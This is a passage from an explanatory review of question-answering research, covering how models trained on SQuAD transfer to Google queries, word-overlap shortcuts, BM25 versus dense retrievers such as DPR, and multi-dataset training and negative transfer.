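Sen and Saffari also deleted parts of the test questions. The F1 scores below are for each model on its own dataset.

| Part of the question kept | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 75.6 | 73.5 |
| First half | 36.4 | 61.4 |
| First word | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Nothing | 49.5 | 32.7 |

The model kept 68% of its score when given only the first word of each Google query. The first word is often enough to identify the type of answer, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". The filter on Natural Questions made this shortcut more useful by favouring queries that start with "who", "when" or "where".

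The shortcut works even for a very simple program that reads only the first word of the question and returns the first name or date of the matching type in the passage. The program scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD.

The SQuAD model seems to have needed more of the question, since its score fell by more than half when it was given only half the question. With no question at all it scored 49.5, almost exactly what a model would score by never answering, so this result doesn't show that it had found a better shortcut. Sen and Saffari likewise attribute the rise from 22.8 mainly to unanswerable questions.

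A second shortcut is to look for the part of the passage that repeats the question's words. Sen and Saffari measured overlap as

overlap = (question words that also occur in the passage) / (words in the question)

If a passage contains "was", "the", "Norse" and "leader" but not "who", its overlap with the question "Who was the Norse leader" is 4/5 = 0.8.

As overlap increased, more of the five models correctly answered the answerable questions, but fewer correctly returned nothing for the unanswerable ones. The models seem to have used matching words as a sign that an answer was nearby. If high-overlap questions were simply clearer, the unanswerable ones should have been easier too.

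Two other tests fit this explanation. Shuffling the sentences of each passage left the SQuAD model with 93% of its score and the Google model with 88%, so the models could answer most questions without relying on sentence order. Adding a filler word such as "really" to each question lowered their scores by 6.1 and 5.9 points, respectively. In the Norse example, the extra word lowers the overlap from 0.8 to 4/6 ≈ 0.67 without changing the question's meaning. The filler could have lowered the scores in other ways, though.

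Matching words should work better on SQuAD, whose workers could see the paragraph as they wrote their questions, than on Google queries from people who hadn't seen the page. Guessing from the first word should work better on the Google queries. If each model relied on the shortcut that suited its training data, both would score lower on the other dataset. This is a plausible explanation for the drop in both directions, but Sen and Saffari don't report the average word overlap in each dataset, so we can't say how much of the drop it explains.

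### Changing only the passages

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that whole datasets differ in many ways at once. Even human scores differ by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA.

Miller and colleagues therefore kept SQuAD's method and changed the source of the passages. They reused the original instructions and task interface, matched the original pay after adjusting for inflation, and selected passages of similar length. Workers then wrote new questions about Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. As in the first version of SQuAD, every question was supposed to have an answer, so models could not earn credit for returning nothing.

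Miller and colleagues tested over 100 models that other researchers had submitted to SQuAD's public ranking. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 SQuAD questions. The new Wikipedia set, made by repeating the original procedure with new workers, served as a control. Scores on it differed from those on the original set by only 1.5 points on average.

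| Source of passages | Average drop for models (F1) | Average drop for people (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The small human drops on Reddit and Amazon may have little to do with the passages, because people also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set. People scored 0.3 points lower on Amazon reviews than on that control set, while the models scored about 16 points lower. Better models lost less, but their drops were still large. A large version of BERT fell from 92.7 to 80.8 on Amazon, while an older model, BiDAF, fell from 77.2 to 56.2.

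Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets contained more questions of a difficult kind. They scored the models separately on each type of answer, such as people or numbers, and calculated the average they would expect if only the mix of types had changed. This accounted for only a small part of the drops. The same calculation for differences in sentence structure between question and answer also explained little, and one for the kind of reasoning required explained almost nothing. The cause remains unknown. Reddit posts and reviews are more informal than newspaper articles, but the researchers did not vary informality alone. The questions also changed along with the passages, since workers asked about whatever was in the passages.

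The passage effect can't explain the SQuAD model's drop in performance on Natural Questions, because both datasets use Wikipedia. It probably doesn't explain most of the drop on NewsQA either, since performance fell only a little on *New York Times* articles. But it matters in web search, where a model may have to read a forum post or a product review and could fail on a formal question because of that text.

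### Language models without training on a single dataset

Current language models can answer questions from a passage without fine-tuning on SQuAD or Natural Questions. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including Natural Questions and the four sets from Miller and colleagues. It found early signs that models given only instructions, or a few examples in the prompt, lose fewer points on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

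The best fine-tuned model beat the best model given examples in its prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

At least one recent small model still does worse on Google queries than on SQuAD. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, with the same prompt format for every dataset. They counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match a reference exactly and had an F1 below 0.50. The error rate was 8.5% on SQuAD and 35.4% on Natural Questions. Each figure comes from only 130 questions, but the difference between 11 errors and 46 is too large to put down to chance. The data came from the common format of Fisch and colleagues, which leaves out unanswerable questions, so they don't explain the gap.

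This gap shows that Natural Questions was harder for Gemma under this marking scheme. It doesn't mean the same thing as the 2020 gap, because Gemma hadn't been fine-tuned on SQuAD for the test. The highest error rate, 55.4%, was on SearchQA, which uses quiz clues rather than search queries.

Part of the gap may come from what each dataset accepts as an answer. When BERT was trained and tested on the same dataset, it scored almost as well on Natural Questions as on SQuAD, so the Natural Questions queries can't be inherently much harder to answer in the expected form. But a model that wasn't trained on the dataset it is tested on hasn't learned how much of a phrase to return.

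Sekharan and colleagues show how much such conventions can matter. Without fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.21 and 86.66 EM on SQuAD 2.0. A separate language model judged their non-matching answers using only the passage and question, and accepted about 93% of them as complete and supported, including over 90% of those to questions that SQuAD labels unanswerable. When the judge compared answers with the references instead, it accepted only 35.5% of Claude's and 41.2% of Gemini's non-matching answers to answerable questions. Many answers were thus reasonable readings of the passage but included more or less than the reference. The judge can make mistakes, and Sekharan and colleagues didn't test these models on Google queries, so the size of the gap in stronger models is still unknown.

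Fine-tuning still helps on the dataset itself, raising Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 71.39 to 94.24 EM on SQuAD 2.0, well above both commercial models. It is doubtful that this gain would carry over to other questions. For *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on real prompts from one period, region or group of users. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons against models trained on the target users' prompts. That figure is not a drop in accuracy, and the prompts covered much more than reading comprehension, but the result suggests that real users' questions can be as narrow a training set as paid workers' questions.

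Passages also affect the accuracy of models newer than BERT. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested eight open models on Wikipedia passages that editors had since rewritten, using only questions that the new version still answered and that the model couldn't answer without the passage. Accuracy generally fell as the passage moved further from the version in the model's training data. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the edits hadn't just made the passages unclear. Because the questions stayed the same, the test separates the effect of the passage from that of the query. All eight models were small and some were already old, so the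 results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

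## Questions written by people who had already seen the answer

SQuAD's workers had the passage in front of them when they wrote their questions, so they could reuse its words. People who use a search engine usually don't know the answer and can't know how a page will word it. This difference matters most when a system has to find the passage itself. Sen and Saffari's reading models seemed to treat words shared by the question and passage as a sign that an answer was nearby, and a search model can do the same across all of Wikipedia.

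One SQuAD question names an automobile club in Southern California and asks "what other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide?" Nobody would mention "the divide" without having read the passage, and searching for the question's words would probably find that passage.

Natural Questions contains the query "what is the new orleans saints symbol called". The Wikipedia passage with the answer says the football team's "logo is a simplified fleur-de-lis". The person who typed "symbol" couldn't have known the page would say "logo". A system that searched by matching words found a different passage, in which the Saints "became a symbol for that community", and answered "SkyDome", the name of a stadium.

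### BM25 against learned search

The system that answered "SkyDome" used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't learn from examples and can't connect "symbol" with "logo". A dense retriever can, because it turns the query *q* and each passage *p* into vectors and ranks passages by the product of the two:

s(q, p) = E<sub>Q</sub>(q) · E<sub>P</sub>(p)

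Here E<sub>Q</sub> and E<sub>P</sub> are trained models, usually versions of BERT. Training can give similar vectors to a query about a symbol and a passage about a logo. But a short vector can't record every word of a passage, so it may omit a rare name.

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compares ORQA, a dense retrieval system, with BM25 on five datasets. ORQA divides Wikipedia into 13 million blocks of text and represents each with 128 numbers. A reading model then extracts the answer from the best blocks, and the BM25 system uses the same kind of reading model. The two datasets not yet described are WebQuestions, which comes from Google's search suggestions, and CuratedTREC, which comes from sources such as the query logs of older search engines. The scores are EM on the test questions.

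| Dataset | What the question's writer knew | BM25 | ORQA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Neither answer nor passage | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | Neither answer nor passage | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTREC | Neither answer nor passage | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | The answer | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | The answer and the passage | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

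Lee and colleagues conclude that learned search is crucial when people are looking for an answer they don't have. When the question's writer already knows the answer, they argue, the task resembles traditional search. BM25 is then good enough, and a learned vector of 128 numbers can't match its precise record of every word.

The SQuAD result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. On SQuAD questions that Lee and colleagues held out at random from the training set, ORQA scored 26.5 and BM25 28.1, a gap of only 1.6 points. The large gap appeared on the test questions, which come from other articles. Lee and colleagues attribute ORQA's drop to SQuAD's questions covering only 536 articles, which lets a retriever learn those articles instead of learning to search. They recommend against using SQuAD to train and test such systems. Still, ORQA didn't beat BM25 even on articles it had trained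 on, and its familiarity with them may have hidden part of the advantage BM25 gets from shared words.

### Dense Passage Retriever

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used the same five datasets with a simpler and stronger retriever called DPR. It searches 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages, each represented by 768 numbers, and learns directly from pairs of questions and passages. They mainly measured top-20 accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the 20 highest-ranked passages contains the answer.

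| Dataset | Training questions | BM25 | DPR trained on this dataset | DPR trained on all but SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58,880 | 59.1 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| TriviaQA | 60,413 | 66.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| WebQuestions | 2,474 | 55.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| CuratedTREC | 1,125 | 70.9 | 79.8 | 89.1 |
| SQuAD | 70,096 | 68.8 | 63.2 | 51.6 |

SQuAD was the only dataset on which BM25 beat the trained retriever, even though it supplied the most training questions. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest this happened because SQuAD's questions share many words with their passages, and because the passages come from very few articles. They left SQuAD out of the combined training set because they expected such a small selection of articles to bias the retriever.

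Combined training helped the smallest dataset most. Top-20 accuracy rose by 9.3 points on CuratedTREC, 1.8 on WebQuestions and only 1.0 on Natural Questions, and fell by 0.6 on TriviaQA. Exact match (EM), which scores the final answers, rose from 25.9 to 49.4 on CuratedTREC and from 34.6 to 42.4 on WebQuestions, but stayed at 41.5 on Natural Questions and 56.8 on TriviaQA. The EM gains can't all be credited to the retriever, because for the two small datasets Karpukhin and colleagues also started from a reading model trained on Natural Questions.

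*A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) found that the BM25 scores in the original DPR comparison were too low. This matters for TriviaQA, where DPR's win seems to contradict Lee and colleagues because trivia writers know the answer. In the rerun, DPR trained on several datasets combined, but not on SQuAD, beat BM25 by 16.6 points on Natural Questions, 12.6 on WebQuestions, 8.1 on CuratedTREC and 2.5 on TriviaQA, and lost by 19.1 on SQuAD. So the more the question writer knew, the worse DPR did relative to BM25. Part of the SQuAD deficit comes from the lack of SQuAD training, since DPR trained on SQuAD is about 8 points behind the corrected BM25 score.

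### A retriever trained only on Google queries

Karpukhin and colleagues also trained DPR on Natural Questions alone and tested it on the two small datasets of real queries. This version scored 69.9 on WebQuestions and 86.3 on CuratedTREC, 3 to 5 points below the best DPR results and far above BM25. On CuratedTREC it beat the retriever trained on that dataset's own 1,125 questions.

*Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (Sciavolino, 2021) compared the same retriever with retrievers trained on each target dataset. It was 4.3 points behind on WebQuestions, 9.0 on TriviaQA and 14.3 on SQuAD. The gap was therefore also larger when the question writers knew more about the answer.

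However, a retriever can also do much worse when it is trained on one set of real search queries and tested on another. *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval* (Ren, Qu and colleagues, 2022) trained a newer retriever, RocketQAv2, on either Natural Questions or MS MARCO. Each test query scored 1 if the first correct passage ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second and so on, or 0 if no correct passage made the top ten. The scores were then averaged and multiplied by 100. On MS MARCO's Bing queries, the retriever trained on Google queries scored 22.4, compared with 38.8 for the one trained on Bing queries. On Natural Questions' Google queries, the retriever trained on Bing queries scored 50.8, compared with 61.1 for the one trained on Google queries. Nobody had the passage in front of them when they typed these queries, so having seen the answer can't explain the lower scores. The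 passages also differed, since Natural Questions takes them from Wikipedia and MS MARCO from the wider web.

### How shared words shape what a retriever learns

During training, DPR sees a question with one correct passage *p*<sup>+</sup> and several wrong ones *p*<sup>−</sup>. It turns the scores into a probability for the correct passage:

P = e<sup>s(q, p⁺)</sup> / (e<sup>s(q, p⁺)</sup> + Σ e<sup>s(q, p⁻)</sup>)

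The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the correct passage. The size of its gradient with respect to that passage's score is proportional to 1 − P, so the model hardly changes when P is already near 1.

Suppose that a retriever has so far learned only to count shared names and nouns, and that there is one wrong passage. A question in the style of SQuAD might share five such words with the correct passage and one with the wrong passage. Then

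P = e<sup>5</sup> / (e<sup>5</sup> + e<sup>1</sup>) ≈ 0.98

and 1 − P is about 0.02. Counting words already works, so the retriever has almost no reason to learn anything else.

For the Saints query, suppose that the correct passage contains "New", "Orleans" and "Saints", while the wrong one contains these and "symbol". Then

P = e<sup>3</sup> / (e<sup>3</sup> + e<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 0.27

and 1 − P is about 0.73, roughly 40 times as large. Counting words ranks the wrong passage first, and training pushes the model to connect "symbol" with "logo". A retriever that sees only questions of the first kind never gets this push. When it later meets a query worded unlike the passage, it prefers whichever passage repeats the query's words.

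The numbers are invented, and a real retriever starts from BERT, which already has some information about related words. But Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. Before training ORQA on questions, they trained it to match a sentence from Wikipedia with the text around it. For example, the retriever has to match a sentence about being "slower than horses" to a passage about zebras, though the sentence never names them. They deleted the sentence from the passage in 90% of cases and left it in for the other 10% so that the retriever would also learn to match words.

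They then varied how often they deleted the sentence from its passage and tested the finished systems on Natural Questions. When they never deleted it, every word of the practice query was also in the correct passage. EM fell by 6 points, and the results were almost identical to BM25's. When they always deleted it, EM fell by almost 10 points. The first result is the best evidence that high overlap in training produces a system that mostly matches words, though copying a whole sentence is more extreme than anything SQuAD's workers did. Later training on Google queries didn't correct this, perhaps because the passage vectors stayed fixed during that stage.

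The experiment also suggests that a retriever needs both skills. Ram, Shachaf and colleagues built a similar balance into their training in *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) by randomly keeping or removing a phrase that the practice query shared with its passage. Even when trained on Google queries, DPR depends heavily on shared words. *What Are You Token About?* (2022) translated DPR's query vectors back into words, and for 71% of Natural Questions queries, the highest-scoring word occurred in both the query and the correct passage.

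Training a retriever on harder wrong passages also teaches it to rely on more than word matching. Karpukhin and colleagues gave each training question a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. Adding these passages raised top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions from 73.0% to 78.0%.

The mechanism doesn't explain why DPR trained on SQuAD still did worse than BM25 on SQuAD. If high overlap had simply made DPR a good word matcher, the two should have been about equal. DPR apparently learned to favour shared words without matching them as precisely as BM25 does. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Karpukhin and colleagues measured the harm directly by training a retriever on SQuAD and testing it on search queries.

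### Other explanations for BM25's lead

The small number of articles can't be the whole explanation, because BM25 also does better on other datasets with high overlap. Ren and colleagues tested retrievers on six datasets that the retrievers hadn't been trained on, and calculated each query's word overlap with the correct passage. BM25 generally did better where overlap was high, and dense retrievers did better where it was low. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with high overlap, BM25 scored 62.2 and the retriever trained on Bing queries scored 48.0. On the financial questions in FiQA, where overlap is low, the scores were 29.7 and 35.1. Unfamiliar scientific terms may account for some of the gap on SciFact.

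Rare names are another possible cause. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) generated questions from a database, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" Nobody wrote these with a passage in view, yet dense retrievers did far worse than BM25. The dense retrievers could handle common names, but they could handle rare ones only if the same question pattern had occurred in training. BM25's lead on SQuAD may therefore come partly from names that a question writer would have had to use even without seeing the passage.

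Some SQuAD questions are also poor search queries. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that many lack context without their paragraph, such as the question about automobile clubs, which mentions "the divide" without explaining it. This lowers scores for every system, but probably more for one that relies on meaning than for one that can look up the exact phrase.

Word order seems to matter little. Sciavolino trained a retriever on Natural Questions with the words of every training query shuffled, then tested it on normal questions. Shuffling changed top-20 accuracy from 75.0 to 75.2 on Natural Questions and from 43.9 to 42.5 on SQuAD. So the poor transfer to SQuAD doesn't come from the retriever getting used to the word order of Google queries. Seeing the passage affects which words people use in their questions, and shuffling leaves those words unchanged.

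### Closing the gap on SQuAD

Later researchers closed the gap mostly by giving dense retrievers better word matching. The simplest method is to add a word-matching score to the dense retriever's score. Ma and colleagues did this with BM25 and DPR, and the combination outperformed either one alone on SQuAD and Natural Questions.

In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) built word matching into the vectors themselves. They used 37 million Wikipedia sentences as queries and trained a dense retriever to treat BM25's top ten passages for each as correct. They then joined its vectors to DPR's. The combined model, SPAR, beat BM25 on SQuAD, which shows that dense vectors can match words well when trained to do so.

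Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever*, trained a retriever called ART without labelled passages. For each question, ART finds 32 passages, and a separate language model estimates how probable the question's words are given each passage. ART then learns to rank the passages according to those estimates.

| Top-20 accuracy | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
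|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| DPR, trained on all but SQuAD | 52.0 | 79.5 |
| DPR and BM25 together | 75.1 | 82.6 |
| SPAR | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| ART, trained on four datasets including SQuAD | 74.7 | 82.0 |

Including SQuAD didn't hurt ART on Google queries, since it scored 81.6 when trained on Natural Questions alone. The bias that led Karpukhin and colleagues to exclude SQuAD is therefore not inevitable. But ART still did worse on SQuAD when trained only on Google queries, scoring 68.0, which is 7.3 points below the version trained on SQuAD's questions. DPR lost about twice as much, 14.3 points. ART also started from better pretraining than DPR, so its training method may not explain the whole difference.

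Researchers still use both kinds of question. *Investigating Multi-layer Representations for Dense Passage Retrieval* (2025) trained retrievers that represent each passage with several vectors, and found that changing the number of vectors had similar effects on SQuAD and Natural Questions. The effects could be similar even if the retrievers scored lower on one dataset, so this doesn't show whether the strongest current retrievers still do worse on one kind of question.

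Copied wording is now also a problem in questions written by language models, which are given the passage too. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) used one set of such questions, filtered out those that overlapped too much with the evidence, and paraphrased questions to make their wording less similar to it. As a check, it measured how often BM25 ranked a correct passage first. The rate was low, though higher than the 22.7% on QASPER, a dataset of human-written questions. This supports the claim that the filtering worked, but counting shared words would be a more direct test, because BM25 can also fail when many passages in a collection contain the same terms.

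## Training one model on several question sets

A model trained on one set of questions usually does worse on another, so an obvious remedy is to train it on several sets together. In *MULTIQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) tried this with ten reading comprehension datasets, one of which consists of real Google queries. A model trained on a mixture of five other datasets got an exact-match score of 34.0 on these queries, compared with 23.6 for a model trained on SQuAD alone. But training on a single dataset of trivia questions worked about as well, so variety can't fully explain the improvement.

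### Google queries in MultiQA

A larger dataset can produce a better model simply because it has more examples. Talmor and Berant therefore trained a separate copy of BERT-Base on 75,000 examples from each large dataset. Their mixture is the same size, with 15,000 examples from each of five datasets. One of the five is HotpotQA, for which workers wrote questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph.

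They tested the models on CQ, a set of about 2,000 Google queries. Its passages are web snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows with its results. The table gives each model's EM before and after further training on CQ's 1,300 training queries.

| Training data | Passages | Zero-shot EM on CQ | EM after training on CQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 23.6 | 36.9 |
| NewsQA | News articles | 24.1 | 36.9 |
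| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 27.7 | 34.4 |
| SearchQA | Web snippets | 30.3 | 40.5 |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| TriviaQA | Web snippets | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Mixture of five | Mixed | 34.0 | 42.6 |
| None | – | – | 30.8 |

The two versions of TriviaQA have the same questions, so the 5.1-point gap between them comes from the passages. SQuAD and the Wikipedia version of TriviaQA both use Wikipedia, so the 6.7-point gap between them comes mostly from other differences, including the style of the questions. Passages therefore account for a little under half of the 11.8-point gap between SQuAD and the best dataset. This split is rough because SQuAD's passages are single paragraphs and TriviaQA's are whole pages.

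Another test confirms that passages matter. On trivia questions with Google snippets, a model trained on such snippets scored 60.7 EM, while one trained on trivia questions with Wikipedia pages scored 48.4. But matching passages aren't enough. SearchQA and CQ both use Google snippets, yet training on SearchQA's quiz clues prepared the model for CQ no better than training on trivia questions with Wikipedia pages did.

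The amount of training data mattered less than its kind. Training on SQuAD's 75,000 examples gave a lower score than training on CQ's own 1,300 queries (23.6 against 30.8), while training on 75,000 trivia questions with snippets gave a higher one. When Talmor and Berant increased the mixture from 37,000 examples to 375,000, the CQ score rose from 30.9 to 36.1, less than half the gain from changing the dataset. They report an average improvement of 26% over five small datasets, compared with 17% on CQ. DROP, a set of questions about quantities, raised that average considerably because its score went from 6.3 to 11.3.

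After further training on just the 1,300 real queries, the SQuAD model was 3.1 points behind the model trained on trivia with snippets, down from 11.8. The model trained on the mixture now did best, almost 12 points above a model trained on CQ alone. So the broad training was useful, but the model needed some real queries to get the most out of it.

CQ is too small to settle the closest comparisons. Training used 1,300 of its roughly 2,000 queries, which left at most about 700 for this test. The 1.4-point difference between the mixture and the best single dataset therefore amounts to ten queries or fewer.

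The queries may also be unusually clean, because they come from Google Suggest, which proposes ways to complete a query. Its suggestions are probably spelled correctly more often than what people type. The results are therefore weak evidence about misspelled queries or strings of keywords. Researchers originally collected CQ for questioning a database of facts, which may be another reason trivia questions were good preparation.

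### A map of the datasets

Talmor and Berant also drew a map in which datasets sit close together if models transfer well between them. They treated each pair of datasets as if a spring connected them and let a simulation find where the datasets would come to rest. The force between datasets 1 and 2 is

F(D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>) = P<sub>12</sub> / P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>21</sub> / P<sub>1</sub>

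where P<sub>12</sub> is the EM on dataset 2 of a model trained on dataset 1, and P<sub>2</sub> is the EM on dataset 2 of a model trained on dataset 2. A force of 2 would mean that nothing is lost, on average, in the two directions. The SQuAD model scored 31.8 on NewsQA, where the NewsQA model scored 46.0. In the other direction the scores were 60.4 and 78.0. The force is

31.8 / 46.0 + 60.4 / 78.0 ≈ 0.691 + 0.774 ≈ 1.47

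On the map, datasets with web snippets form one group, and datasets with Wikipedia passages lie near one another. Datasets with questions written by workers also lie close together.

The measure is misleading for small datasets. If only one direction has a result, the formula doubles that direction's ratio, so the force between SQuAD and CQ is 2 × 23.6 / 30.8 ≈ 1.53. This makes SQuAD look slightly closer to Google queries than to NewsQA, but the force is inflated because CQ has so few training queries that the score in the denominator, 30.8, is low.

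### The MRQA competition

Fisch and colleagues converted 18 datasets to one format for a competition, the MRQA 2019 shared task. Ten teams trained systems on the same six datasets. The organisers used the other 12 only for testing and kept six of those secret. The best system, from Baidu, averaged 72.5 F1 on the 12 test sets, 10.7 points above the organisers' BERT-Large model. That model had also trained on all six training datasets, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of pooling them.

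Better pretraining probably explains much of the improvement. The top three systems all used XLNet, a newer pretrained model than BERT, and Baidu combined it with another, ERNIE 2.0. Also training on other language tasks raised one team's score on the development data by 0.7 points but didn't improve Baidu's best model. Another team trained its model to remove information about which dataset an example came from, hoping it would learn features common to all of them. This added 1.9 points with BERT-Base but only 0.4 with BERT-Large.

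How the teams selected and ordered the training data did make some difference. A team from Hong Kong found that shuffling all six datasets together worked better than training on one after another. Apple's team gained up to 1.5 points on the six test sets with development data by including pieces of long passages that didn't contain the answer, so that the model learned to reject them. Using fewer examples from TriviaQA and SearchQA also improved its results.

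Apple's result seems to contradict MultiQA, where training on trivia questions was the best preparation for Google queries. The likely reason is that only one of the 12 MRQA test sets uses web snippets as passages. The best mix of training datasets therefore depends on the kind of passages the model will be given.

The competition is also weak evidence about search. Natural Questions was one of the training sets, and Fisch and colleagues list none of the test sets as coming from search logs. The closest is TREC, which they list as crowdsourced. It is the CuratedTREC collection, which Lee and colleagues trace partly to old query logs. Questions written independently of the passage are more like search queries, and on datasets with such questions the best system beat BERT-Large by 9.2 points, compared with 11.9 points on datasets whose questions depended on the passage.

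### Negative transfer

Extra datasets can also make a model worse, which researchers call negative transfer. In MultiQA, BERT scored 52.9 EM on WikiHop, a dataset of artificial questions built from database entries, when it trained on WikiHop alone. Training on any other dataset first lowered the score, and training on the mixture lowered it to 50.5.

A common explanation is that the datasets push the model's shared weights in different directions. The gradient *g* of a dataset's error shows how that error changes as each weight increases. Training on dataset *i* moves the weights by −η*g<sub>i</sub>*, where η is a small step size. The error *L<sub>j</sub>* on another dataset then changes by about

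ΔL<sub>j</sub> ≈ −η (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>j</sub>)

If the product of the two gradients is negative, a step that helps dataset *i* harms dataset *j*. *CRLoMTL* (2026) calls a negative product a common sign of conflict, and *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) notes that earlier research identified such conflicts as a main cause of negative transfer.

Suppose that a model has only two weights. The first controls how strongly it favours parts of the passage that repeat the question's words, and the second controls a skill that is useful everywhere, such as recognising dates. Let the gradient be (−3, −1) for SQuAD and (1, −2) for Google queries. Increasing the first weight lowers the error on SQuAD and raises it on Google queries, while increasing the second lowers both. The product is

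(−3 × 1) + (−1 × −2) = −1

In this invented example, with η = 0.1, a step on SQuAD alone raises the error on Google queries by 0.1. In an equal mixture, the average gradient is (−1, −1.5), its product with the Google gradient is 2, and the error on Google queries falls by 0.2. Training on Google queries alone would lower it by 0.5, so the model still improves with the mixture, but more slowly. If SQuAD makes up 90% of the mixture, the average gradient becomes (−2.6, −1.1), the product is −0.4, and the error on Google queries rises by 0.04. Changing the proportions can therefore change whether the error rises or falls, even when the datasets stay the same.

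Imbalance between datasets can do harm even when the tasks don't clearly conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained one model to predict both the hardness of alloys, for which it had few measurements, and their electrical resistivity. As the resistivity data grew from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the accuracy of the hardness predictions (R²) rose from 0.830 to 0.866. At 25,000 examples, about 31 times as many as for hardness, it fell to 0.756. Yet the two tasks' gradients were almost exactly at right angles on average, which means the tasks did not consistently conflict.

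*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) names another cause, that the model has too little shared capacity for all its tasks. The MultiQA results are consistent with this. When Talmor and Berant used the larger BERT-Large, further training on one of the datasets in the mixture did not improve results, which they attributed to the model's capacity.

Extra data is most likely to outweigh these problems when the target dataset is small. A model trained on 1,300 queries has seen too few to learn the task well, so even poorly matched examples can teach it something, but they have less to add once it has seen 75,000. Talmor and Berant measured this on five large datasets with two models, BERT and the older DocQA. They first trained each model on the most similar other dataset and then on increasing amounts of the target dataset. In five of the ten cases, the earlier training still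 helped when the model had all 75,000 target examples. In the other five, training on the target dataset alone worked better once there were 30,000 to 50,000 target examples. To reach 95% of its full score, a model needed 49% of the target examples with the earlier training and 86% without it.

### Separate weights for each dataset

If conflicts over shared weights are the problem, giving each dataset some weights of its own might help. In *Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering*, Friedman, Dodge and Chen (2021) added a small module called an adapter for each of the six MRQA training sets. Each adapter has about 1% as many weights as the main model, RoBERTa-base, an improved version of BERT. They trained the main model and the adapters together, then froze the shared weights and continued to train each adapter on its own dataset.

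| Training (F1) | SQuAD | NewsQA | Natural Questions | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each dataset | 90.9 | 70.3 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| One model for all six | 91.8 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| Shared model with adapters | 92.4 | 72.1 | 80.9 | 82.2 |

Pooling didn't lower the score on any of the six datasets, so there was no negative transfer by this measure. But it added 2.0 points on NewsQA and only 0.3 on Natural Questions, the set of Google queries. Adapters raised the Natural Questions score by another 1.4 points, all of it in the last stage, when each adapter trained separately. One reason may be that joint training reaches its best score on easy datasets early, as Friedman and colleagues found, so whenever training stops, the model is past its best on some datasets and still improving on others.

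They also tried dynamic sampling, which draws more examples from the datasets on which the model is furthest below its potential. It averaged 81.4, slightly less than ordinary pooling, perhaps because the datasets were already balanced in size. Re-weighting by cross-entropy difference had helped Xu and colleagues more, but they used different datasets and a different model.

A new dataset has no adapter of its own, so for zero-shot tests the researchers averaged the weights of the six existing adapters. The model with the averaged adapter scored 63.5 F1 on six unseen datasets, compared with 62.1 for ordinary pooling. Averaging adapters that had been trained without a jointly trained model gave only 42.7. None of the unseen datasets consists of search queries, so the experiment doesn't show whether adapters would help with them.

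### Removing datasets from the training of search models

Developers now usually train retrievers on mixtures too. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) names MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and PubMed as the de facto standard, a mixture of real queries and questions written for the datasets. Researchers had already trained DPR on several datasets in 2020, and many developers now add far more to the standard mixture.

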